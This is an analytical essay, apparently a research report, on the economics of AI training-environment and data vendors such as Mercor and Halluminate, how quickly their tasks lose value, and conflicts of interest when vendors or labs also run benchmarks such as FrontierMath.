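Foody's figure of 2.5 million expert hours in a quarter implies that the experts earned roughly $80 an hour, if that quarter was typical of the first half of 2026. At that rate, two-thirds of a $500 task's price would pay for about four hours of work, and two-thirds of a $2,000 task's price for about 16. Four hours is little time to write a realistic legal task, its documents and a fair rubric, which may be one reason that cheaper tasks have more defects.

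In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the round included a purchase of employees' shares, and that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much of the money was new funding for the company. Foody had said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. The valuation is about ten times that revenue and, at a 33% margin, about 30 times what Mercor would have left before paying for staff, offices and research.

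Investors paying that much presumably expect margins to rise. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% next year and 56% in 2030. It also expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and model developers to supply less than a third of revenue by 2030. That would be a large drop from 91%, and Mercor was presenting these forecasts to potential investors.

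Foody (2026) describes Mercor's plan for getting there in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. A business can start with an open model and train it for its own work at a fraction of what a leading lab spends, and Mercor would supply the evaluations and training data. Mercor's fundraising documents already list the financial companies Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp as customers. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the round, told Riley that demand will spread as open models become good enough for companies to build on. The plan is plausible, but an ordinary company needs a model that does its own work well, so it may need far less data than a lab trying to improve at every profession.

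Halluminate has chosen to keep its focus on the labs. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that it is profitable and has mid-eight-figure annualised revenue, based on work already delivered and paid for. If that means about $50 million, it is more than $5 million for each of its nine employees, although practising deal professionals also write and review its tasks. Wu regards the focus as a strength and says selling to other businesses isn't a priority today. Halluminate already sells to four of the top five American closed-model labs, so it has almost no room to add another customer of that size, and losing one could cost it around a quarter of its revenue.

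Small contracts make it easy for start-ups to enter the market and for labs to replace them. The Information concludes that these companies seem to lack lasting protection against competition and that their best days may soon be over. Das, by contrast, says that Mercor's years of work with the labs have produced "something hard to replicate". A large network of experts is probably harder to copy than a cloned website. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor got its clones by buying Deeptune, a start-up that Foody had personally backed.

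### When the customer does the work itself

Labs already compete with their suppliers. Mercor's margin is 33%, so a lab that spends $100 million with it could save at most $33 million by hiring the same experts directly at the same pay. That saving would have to cover the cost of recruiting, managing and checking thousands of part-time specialists, many of whom the lab may need for only a few weeks. If Mercor's margin rises to 46% next year, as it forecasts, the maximum saving would be $46 million. Higher margins would therefore give labs more reason to do the work themselves, unless Mercor achieves them by using fewer expert hours and charging less for each task.

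Labs can also work directly with the companies whose products vendors copy. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the online-commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain don't know the details but think it likely that these companies often help create environments or tasks. A company that owns a product knows its unusual cases better than any vendor copying it. Other companies are hostile to AI agents. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, so a lab that wants to train a model to shop online may still need a clone.

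In China, at least one large buyer has moved the other way. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, once relied on data from its own products and labelling teams, but over the past year and a half it has bought large amounts of data from outside suppliers at high prices, according to Huxiu. One reason is that models now need records of how people do private work, which ByteDance doesn't have despite its traffic. In August 2026, the company made AI data a top-level department, responsible for both outside purchasing and evaluation. A strong internal data team can therefore lead a company to buy more, because the team knows better what data is missing.

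Labs still spend little on data compared with computing. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each of the leading labs spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which covers more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A lab with a budget that large may bring the work in-house more to protect confidentiality than to save the vendor's margin.

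### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, Mercor was breached in a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through its suppliers' software or services. According to Huxiu, the breach involved 4 terabytes of data and led to class-action lawsuits, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. In July, 茄子 reported that Meta had not resumed the work.

A vendor's files can reveal what each customer is training its models to do and what it counts as good work. An exclusive contract can forbid the vendor to sell this information, but it can't prevent theft. A lab could limit the damage by splitting its orders among vendors so that none sees its whole plan, but it would then have to check the security of more suppliers, many of them tiny.

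The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's sales much. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion three months later, even without Meta's business. Either the remaining labs were satisfied with its security, or they needed its experts too much to leave.

### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell to Chinese labs. In the best-known estimate, Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes, two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. This second-hand figure covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate figure for environments. It averages about $83 million per lab, roughly a twelfth of Hovde's estimate for each leading lab.

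According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, sales teams from the largest American data companies went to a machine learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers, and found Chinese labs with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

On 11 November, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varied by company and doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. In the most specific case, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

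Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis believe that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a large part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Surge AI's evidence for its own product includes training GLM-4.6 on its simulated retailer. If Kourabi and Patel are right, the "untrained" model may already have learned from some of Surge AI's earlier work.

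A dispute over selling training data to Chinese customers became public in early December. According to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian account of a Forbes report, the founders of Scale AI and Micro1, another data vendor, criticised Mercor for such sales. Mercor's chief executive confirmed the sales but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At $2 billion of annualised revenue, that would be less than $20 million a year, or under 4% of the $500 million in such sales that Forbes reported. If his figure and Forbes's are both right, other vendors make nearly all of these sales.

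Mercor seems to want a larger share. It plans to open an office in Asia next year and is looking for more customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the United States should restrict such sales. It calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient in AI training and objects to American companies and experts helping Chinese labs catch up. The case for restrictions is strongest for environments that teach skills such as hacking or working with dangerous biology. ChinaTalk raised the risk from such environments, but its investigation did not establish that any of the reported sales involved either field.

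A ban would slow the Chinese labs less if they could quickly replace American suppliers, and they have already begun to do so. In September 2026, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors led by Alibaba and including Tencent. Chinese vendors would probably find it easier to copy office software and write coding tasks than to recruit American lawyers and bankers, so a ban might slow progress most in Western professional work. It would also leave companies such as UniPat with fewer competitors.

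## How an environment loses its value as models improve

A task is worth buying only while a model fails it often enough to learn from it, and training on the task ends that period. Suppose a lab buys contract-editing tasks in which later emails replace earlier instructions, and its model passes 5% of the time. RL rewards the attempts that found the latest email, and the pass rate climbs to 30% and then to 70%, the point at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard the tasks. The vendor then has to find out what the improved model still gets wrong and build new tasks.

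A gap can also close before the vendor has sold anything. Training in one field often improves a model in others, so a weakness a vendor finds in spring may be gone from models released in autumn. Epoch AI has discussed a benchmark that takes four months to develop and is already saturated on release. It considers this result useful because it shows how far models have come, but a vendor of training tasks in the same position has spent four months on work that no leading lab wants.

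Tasks lose their value faster than the software around them. In *RL Environments are Worthless*, Chakra Labs, a vendor, compares an environment to a book of practice exams, which is only as good as its questions. It reports that labs expect tasks with a pass@5 below 30%, meaning that a model given five attempts succeeds at least once less than 30% of the time. That implies a pass rate below about 7% per attempt. Chakra Labs presents task design as its product, so the title is partly a sales pitch, but a vendor with a sound copy of Slack can keep it and write harder tasks when a model outgrows the old ones.

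### The "Moore's law of environments"

Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that the complexity of his company's environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the leading models. He calls this the "Moore's law of environments", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At Wu's rate, environments would have to become about 8 to 16 times as complex in two years.

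Wu counts longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files as complexity. If complexity grew only through added files, the 160-file data room in Halluminate's redlining task would need 1,280 to 2,560 files two years later. Vendors also have to make tasks harder than current models require, because the required complexity would grow by 41–59% during a four-month project. Tasks that were just hard enough at the start would be too easy by the end.

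Costs could become a problem too. Foody gives the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin. If the hours grew with the complexity, the same kind of task would cost $12,000 to $24,000 after two years, above Mercor's current price range of $50 to $10,000. Having models fill the data rooms would save only some of those hours.

Wu's figure is a founder's estimate, with no published measurements to support it and no definition of complexity that an outsider could apply. The estimate also favors Wu's company, which sells replacement environments. The closest independent measure is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated how fast this horizon is growing, mostly using software tasks.

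| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halluminate's estimate of required complexity | 6–8 months | 8–16 times |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13 times |
| Time horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Time horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |

Wu's range fits the long-run trend but is far below the recent trends. Progress may be slower in finance than in software, or a task may not need 300 times the complexity to take 300 times as long. The fastest trend is the least certain because it covers the shortest period and depends on long tasks. METR's collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

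Making tasks longer doesn't guarantee that they will be useful for training, because tasks of the right length can still be too easy or too hard for the model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and a task with a 5% pass rate fails all six runs 74% of the time, so some of the tasks GPT-5 appeared to always fail may have been learnable.

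The required pace may also be rising. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development). If Wu's estimate reflected the older pace, twice the speed would mean doubling every three to four months, or a 64- to 256-fold increase in two years. But he gave his estimate in October 2026, so it probably already includes some of the acceleration.

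### How quickly tests wore out

Benchmarks offer more evidence, because their scores are public. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This suggests that many benchmarks saturate early, although the increase with age was not statistically significant.

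Their measure doesn't match what a vendor means by a used-up task. It compares the best model with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = score gap ÷ standard error of the gap

A benchmark counts as saturated at an index of 0.7 or higher, which means the best and fifth-best models are no more than about 0.6 standard errors apart. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on that test, the test is saturated when the fifth-best scores above roughly 72.5%. A test on which the top five models all scored 40% would also count as saturated, although a lab could still learn a great deal from training on such tasks.

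Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks stayed useful longer. Expert-written benchmarks also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but they were newer on average. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though this finding is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks. In any case, secrecy wouldn't stop a model from improving at the underlying work.

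METR's tests show how quickly added hard tasks can stop being enough to measure new models. In January 2026, METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31. By 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were hard enough. The updated version of the tests that METR released in November adds much longer tasks.

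Coding benchmarks changed almost as fast. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. By June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems from the vendor Datacurve, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Faulty tests and leaked answers caused part of this turnover, so models learned the work more slowly than it suggests. A vendor loses the sale either way, since a lab has little use for tasks with known answers.

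### The case against starting such a company

If tasks lose their value this quickly, a company that makes them may not last long. Once a model has learned a skill, it can produce practically unlimited examples of it, so the data that taught the skill has almost no resale value. Something similar happened to low-paid data labellers, whom labs stopped needing for simpler work once models could do it just as well.

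The easiest gaps also close first. Vendors have already cloned the best-known shopping and office sites, and a model that has learned to use several websites can usually use another without special training. The remaining work, such as surgery, is much harder to simulate. Anyone with a coding agent can now build a simple clone, and open collections of environments give labs a free alternative. The most durable business may therefore be recruiting and managing experts, but demand for that can also collapse quickly.

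The claim about easy gaps fits the evidence. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder had seen coding tasks move from simple fixes towards working as engineers do, across a code editor, a project tracker and GitHub. The claim that a skill can't be sold again once a model has learned it is too strong, because labs' models don't all learn it at the same time.

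### 365,000 free tasks

The open collections have grown much larger. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* combined 23 existing collections, with about 198,000 software-engineering tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 search tasks. At $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range, these roughly 365,000 tasks would cost $73 million. Prime Intellect also provides the software to run them, and reports training an open model on one of the collections in two days on six servers.

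Software produced many of these tasks. It built the largest collection, SWE-smith, by inserting bugs into working projects and keeping the tests that catch them. For Terminal-Lego, models converted questions from the programmers' site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks. These two collections alone make up more than a quarter of the total.

The headline total overstates how many tasks are ready to use. Prime Intellect checked several collections by confirming that the reference solution passed the tests and that the unmodified project failed them. This filtering cut one collection from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 and another from 4,703 to 2,232. The total still includes the roughly 28,000 rejected tasks, and Prime Intellect has not yet checked some collections. The checks also don't catch tests that reject correct solutions. Prime Intellect says it is working on this, but for now a careful vendor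 can offer better tasks.

Free tasks don't seem to have reduced the labs' spending so far. Many of the collections were available before Prime Intellect gathered them, yet Mercor's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to $2 billion in roughly four months of 2026. Foody says that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At that rate, a lab would take a little over seven months to buy as many tasks as the open collection contains. However, much of what Mercor sells is professional work, and the open collection has no office, legal or financial environments, so Mercor's sales are weak evidence about vendors of ordinary coding tasks.

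Those vendors also face the most pressure from automatic generation. CodeMidas has shown that automatically built coding tasks can improve a model. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 overview, finds the same basic method in systems that generate environments for coding, command-line work and tool use. Because so many teams use this method, it is unlikely to give any one vendor a lasting advantage.

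AI does worse when nobody has supplied a way to check the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation for expert researchers is harder than writing another practice task, and future models may be able to do it. For now, the result supports Foody's view that people have to define good work in most professions. The argument against founding an environment company is therefore strongest for website clones and routine coding tasks, and weaker for work that only specialists can judge.

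### Replies that already bring in money

Halluminate has responded by specialising in finance. It expects its knowledge of the field, its network of experts and its methods of checking work to carry over to new environments, even as the old tasks lose their value. Labs are paying for this, but Halluminate has published no training results, and two years of revenue can't show whether nine people can keep doubling the complexity of the environments.

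Investors still back the idea. Dina reports that Bespoke Labs' $40 million in funding came from the venture firms Wing VC and 8VC and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The insiders may know what their employers need, but their investments are evidence only of their expectations.

Vendors also resell tasks to labs that are behind. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own datasets, which it sells to several buyers. Newer labs generally prefer these, because it would make little sense for ten of them to pay for the same set separately. Mercor hasn't said how much it earns this way. A vendor that sells to a lab six months behind the leaders gains about six more months of sales from the same tasks, unless the lab finds a cheaper source of tasks, such as a stronger open model that can write them.

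Companies that train their own models are a newer market. The financial company Ramp used Prime Intellect's platform to train FastAsk, a 35-billion-parameter model that finds information in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that FastAsk was 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 and 27% faster. Zapier, which connects business applications, built 600 tasks on the same platform. Prime Intellect also worked with Nvidia on 2,500 tasks for training one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

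These are real products, though the results come from a company selling the service. The market is still small for Mercor, which took in about $55 million from customers other than model developers in the first half of 2026. The same cycle applies to these customers. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so Ramp may need new tasks to keep its lead in accuracy, or may decide a general model is good enough. Its speed advantage could last longer, because small models are usually faster and cheaper to run.

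### Replies that are still mostly forecasts

Foody says that Mercor already sells some tasks that would take a person up to a month, and Barber and Denain's interviewees also reported growing interest in longer work. He wants 1,000-hour tasks next, but these are still only planned. Models should take longer to outgrow them, but a lab would need far more computing power for each attempt, and a vendor could afford to test each task only a few times before selling it.

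Simulated colleagues are further off. Existing customer-service environments include a simulated customer who talks to the agent, but simulating a customer is much simpler than simulating a team whose members disagree, interrupt and change their minds. No vendor has reported revenue or training results for a workplace with such a team. A vendor that succeeds could reuse the same files with different colleagues, which might extend the life of an environment at little cost.

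Other vendors hope to build environments with no maximum score. Andon Labs claims this for Vending-Bench, and E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* claims it for environments built from financial-market data. E.env argues that markets get harder as traders succeed, because their trades remove the opportunities that made money. That is true of a live market, but recorded prices don't change when a model trades on them, so E.env would have to keep adding new data. So far, E.env has a waiting list but has published no revenue or training results.

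Reific, a start-up that launched in November 2026, builds environments that stream data from sources such as wind farms and bioreactors. By the company's own account in TrustList's *Reific* (2026), training in them raised an open model's success rate on unseen tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%. The grader compares an agent's actions with what happened instead of with an expert's answer, so it could keep working after models surpass the experts. The tasks can still lose their value, because a model that predicts the wind farm correctly every time has nothing more to learn from it.

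## When the firm that measures the weakness sells the remedy

Several vendors publish benchmarks and sell training tasks for the same kind of work. The menu on Mercor's website, for example, lists the APEX leaderboards and, right after them, "off-the-shelf data". A firm that does both has reason to make models look weak and to favour the labs that pay it. Even an honest vendor can mislead people if it publishes a benchmark of tasks it chose because a particular model failed them.

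### A low score as advertising

Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States that include work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model, and each is a possible product for Mercor. To sell training for one of these occupations, a vendor first has to show that models do the work badly, and it can use a public benchmark to show every lab at once. Halluminate published a best score of 51% on acquisition work in August 2026, and Shao repeated the figure in a report on the company's $30 million funding round in October.

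Labs advertise with benchmarks too. *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*, the Lenny's Newsletter notes to a podcast with Foody, calls evaluations "the sales collateral for AI companies". A lab wants a high score to show its customers. The ideal benchmark for a vendor is one on which models score low at first, leaving room for training, and higher once labs have bought the data.

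A vendor can report a low score for a model even when all its tasks are fair. After Applied Compute trained GLM-5.1 on legal work, the model met 91.3% of the rubric criteria but met every criterion on only 12.6% of tasks. Both figures are accurate, but a firm with more training to sell has a reason to put the lower one in its headline. Changing the harness or time limit can also shift a score by several points.

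Faulty tests also lower scores. OpenAI judged roughly 30% of the tasks in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. But organisations with no training data to sell make similar mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update of its mathematics benchmark corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. A high error rate is poor evidence that a vendor wanted models to fail.

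The incentive probably has more influence on who looks for errors. A vendor loses little by being slow to notice that its benchmark rejects good work, but a lab whose model keeps failing has good reason to investigate. OpenAI audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a FrontierMath data audit among Epoch's 2026 work for OpenAI. Labs' audits are a useful check on vendors, but a lab has less reason to look for errors that raise its own score.

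A lab can also run sample tasks on its own model before buying, so a vendor that exaggerates a gap risks losing the sale. Investors, journalists and companies choosing a model usually can't check a private benchmark this way, so an exaggerated weakness would mislead them most.

### How choosing one model's failures changes a ranking

Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 tasks, but only 250 tasks are solved by both. A vendor looking for gaps in A keeps the 500 tasks that A fails, and B solves 250 of these. A therefore scores 0% on the vendor's set and B scores 50%, although both scored 50% on the full set.

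B's score depends on how much the two models' abilities overlap:

B's score on A's failures = tasks that only B solves ÷ tasks that A fails

| Tasks that both models solve | Tasks that only B solves | A's score on its failures | B's score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 100 | 0% | 20% |
| 250 | 250 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 100% |

Selecting tasks that model A fails makes sense for training A, because it needs practice on the work it can't do. The selection becomes misleading when the vendor publishes a ranking of models based on the same tasks.

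Testing against more models doesn't remove the problem. If the vendor keeps only the 250 tasks that both A and B fail, both score 0%. A third model that is no better overall but solves half of those tasks would score 50%. A newer model can therefore look much better than earlier ones simply because it wasn't available when the vendor chose the tasks, so the first big jump on a new benchmark deserves some suspicion.

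Failures that are partly luck add a second distortion. Suppose a model always passes 400 of the 1,000 tasks, always fails another 400 and passes the remaining 200 half the time. In one attempt at each task, it fails about 500, including about 100 that it could have passed. If the vendor keeps only those 500 and runs the same model again, it passes about 50 of them, so its score rises from 0% to about 10% without any training.

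If a model's score rises ten points between two runs because of regression to the mean, a vendor that trained the model between those runs could credit its data with the gain. A copy of the original model without that training, tested only in the second run, would also appear to be ten points better.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's 48 hardest problems, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch's own harness. The model solved six problems in each run but eight in total, so each run included two successes that the other lacked. If Epoch had kept only the 42 problems that the model failed in one run, the model's score on them would have risen from zero to two in the other. The different harnesses may account for some of the change, but a vendor could easily mistake it for progress.

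To remove the effect of luck, a vendor can choose tasks using one set of attempts and calculate scores from another. A would still be at a disadvantage to B, because the vendor would still be choosing tasks that A tends to fail. A fair ranking needs scores on the full pool of tasks, or on tasks chosen without looking at any model's results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* takes the second approach. Mathematicians contribute unsolved problems from their own research, and Epoch doesn't select them based on how hard they are for AI.

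### Ranking paying customers

Scale AI runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions and expert judges. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. A company that sells training data to the labs it ranks could design tests around its customers' strengths. It could also favour them unintentionally if the people who write the training examples later judge the models.

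Bansal and Maini simulated this second possibility. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models with similar public ratings, in place of two companies' experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of an open Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' answers to 805 questions.

As a judge, GPT-4o picked the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude picked it only 39.1% of the time. In Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, that model led by 7 when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did. A lab could therefore gain a lot on a leaderboard by buying data from the company that runs it, even if no test questions leaked.

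The experiment can't show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 preferences, divided by different totals. One judge could have been neutral while the other caused the whole gap. Both judges were language models, which may recognise their own style more readily than human experts do. Bansal and Maini add that they don't see the effect in SEAL's rankings. Maini worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so he knew the business but had an interest in it.

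In one example from the real market, Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on tasks from the same network of experts that produced a leaderboard's test, and the model reached first place on that leaderboard in corporate law. A lab that buys similar tasks would presumably climb the leaderboard too, without either company breaking a rule, and readers couldn't tell how much of the gain was legal skill.

There are also claims of more blatant cheating. Huxiu's list of grey practices in the data industry includes buying questions to climb leaderboards and paying experts to lend their names to synthetic data. Huxiu presents these as unconfirmed reports, so they show only that people in the industry talk about such deals.

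The evidence that labs themselves adjust tests is somewhat better. Reiter (2025) relays the findings of someone who tested o1 on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that OpenAI had changed the benchmark in a way that raised the model's score. He allows that the change might be defensible but says it made comparisons with other systems meaningless. No vendor was involved, but a lab willing to adjust a test for a better score would also have a use for training tasks that resemble that test.

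Selling to almost every leading lab gives a vendor less reason to favour any one of them. Halluminate sells to four of the top five American closed-model labs, so it would gain little by ranking one of the four above the others. It could still gain by making a lab that doesn't buy look worse than those that do. Mercor, which gets about 91% of its revenue from model developers, has a similar reason to keep them happy.

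Halluminate's investors include individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to its chief executive, Jerry Wu. A researcher who owns part of a supplier benefits when a lab buys from it. Labs can keep such researchers out of purchasing decisions, and they have a strong reason to, since they would otherwise be paying for worse data.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a lab paying for a test on which it then reported a record. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

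Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for its o3 announcement that December. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported on 20 December that o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding in its paper the same day, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*.

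Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company had sponsored the work, but Epoch told only those who asked. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, expressed regret in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

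A lab with the problems and solutions has an advantage even if it keeps them out of training, because it can still tune its model to the test. It can score each checkpoint on the problems and keep the training changes that raise the score. It can also see which areas of mathematics the test covers and buy more data in those areas.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the planned held-out set was too weak because OpenAI would still receive the problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is sound, because a lab that has the problem statements can have mathematicians solve them. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 48 especially hard problems, and withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of them.

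These held-out problems allow a rough check on whether OpenAI's access helped its models. The results come from *FrontierMath Tier 4* and from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
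| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. But all three were tested on the same 20 held-out problems, which may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found neither this difference nor GPT-5.4 Pro's difference on Tier 4 statistically significant.

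The test is too small to settle the question. The ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true advantage could be nothing or more than 20 points. Running another lab's model on the same two groups would show whether the held-out problems differ in difficulty. The table gives no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but a moderate benefit from having them remains possible.

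In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, accepted that OpenAI's sole access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. In response, he committed Epoch to owning its future benchmarks, offering AI companies equal access and naming funders at release. FrontierMath's results page now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

Epoch applies this policy to its newer benchmark of unsolved problems. A philanthropic grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot. Epoch charges for access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, but promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI's listed work with Epoch in 2026 includes the verifier. A lab could use a verifier to grade answers in training, so Epoch now sells something similar to what environment vendors sell. However, Epoch removes solved problems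 from the benchmark, so a lab can't keep raising its score with answers it has already found.

### What the safeguards can and can't prevent

Held-out tasks work best against leaked answers. They protect a benchmark less when its owner also sells training data, because the owner still has the questions and its experts may be writing similar ones for customers. Testing can also expose the questions. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, the held-out problems went to OpenAI's servers, and Epoch had to trust OpenAI not to collect them.

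Disclosure would let readers decide how much to trust a ranking. Bansal and Maini propose a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which an evaluator declares its business with the companies it ranks. As a practical example, Epoch's list of funders and clients includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Epoch also says it owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies.

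Vendors would find this harder because labs want to hide what they are training their models to do. But a vendor could say which of the labs it ranks are customers without revealing which tasks they ordered. It could also say whether it sells tasks similar to those in the benchmark, which matters more than the size of the contract for interpreting a score.

Bansal and Maini suggest that AI companies separate their evaluation and sales teams, a familiar safeguard in finance. Halluminate could hardly do so with nine employees. Mercor is large enough, but Foody presents its shared expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure as an advantage. To remove the bias that Bansal and Maini simulated, Mercor would need different experts to write the tests, and customers would lose some of what it offers.

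Some evaluators refuse the labs' money. METR relies mainly on donations, says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. That rule would exclude gifts from people like some of Halluminate's investors. METR does accept large amounts of free model use, and it discloses conflicts it can't remove. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says a drawback of independence is that METR has to compete with the labs for staff without being paid by them.

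An evaluator can depend on a lab for more than money. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR acknowledges that its relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Few vendors have described their compromises so openly, and a firm that also needed those companies' orders would be under more pressure.

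Public rankings would be most useful if a vendor wrote the tasks and an outside evaluator selected and ran them, using a published selection rule. The vendor would still supply professional knowledge that organisations such as METR lack, but it would no longer decide which failures counted. The rubrics would still reflect its experts' preferences. A lab needs these safeguards less for its own purchases, because it can measure a dataset's effect directly.

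### Making models more capable

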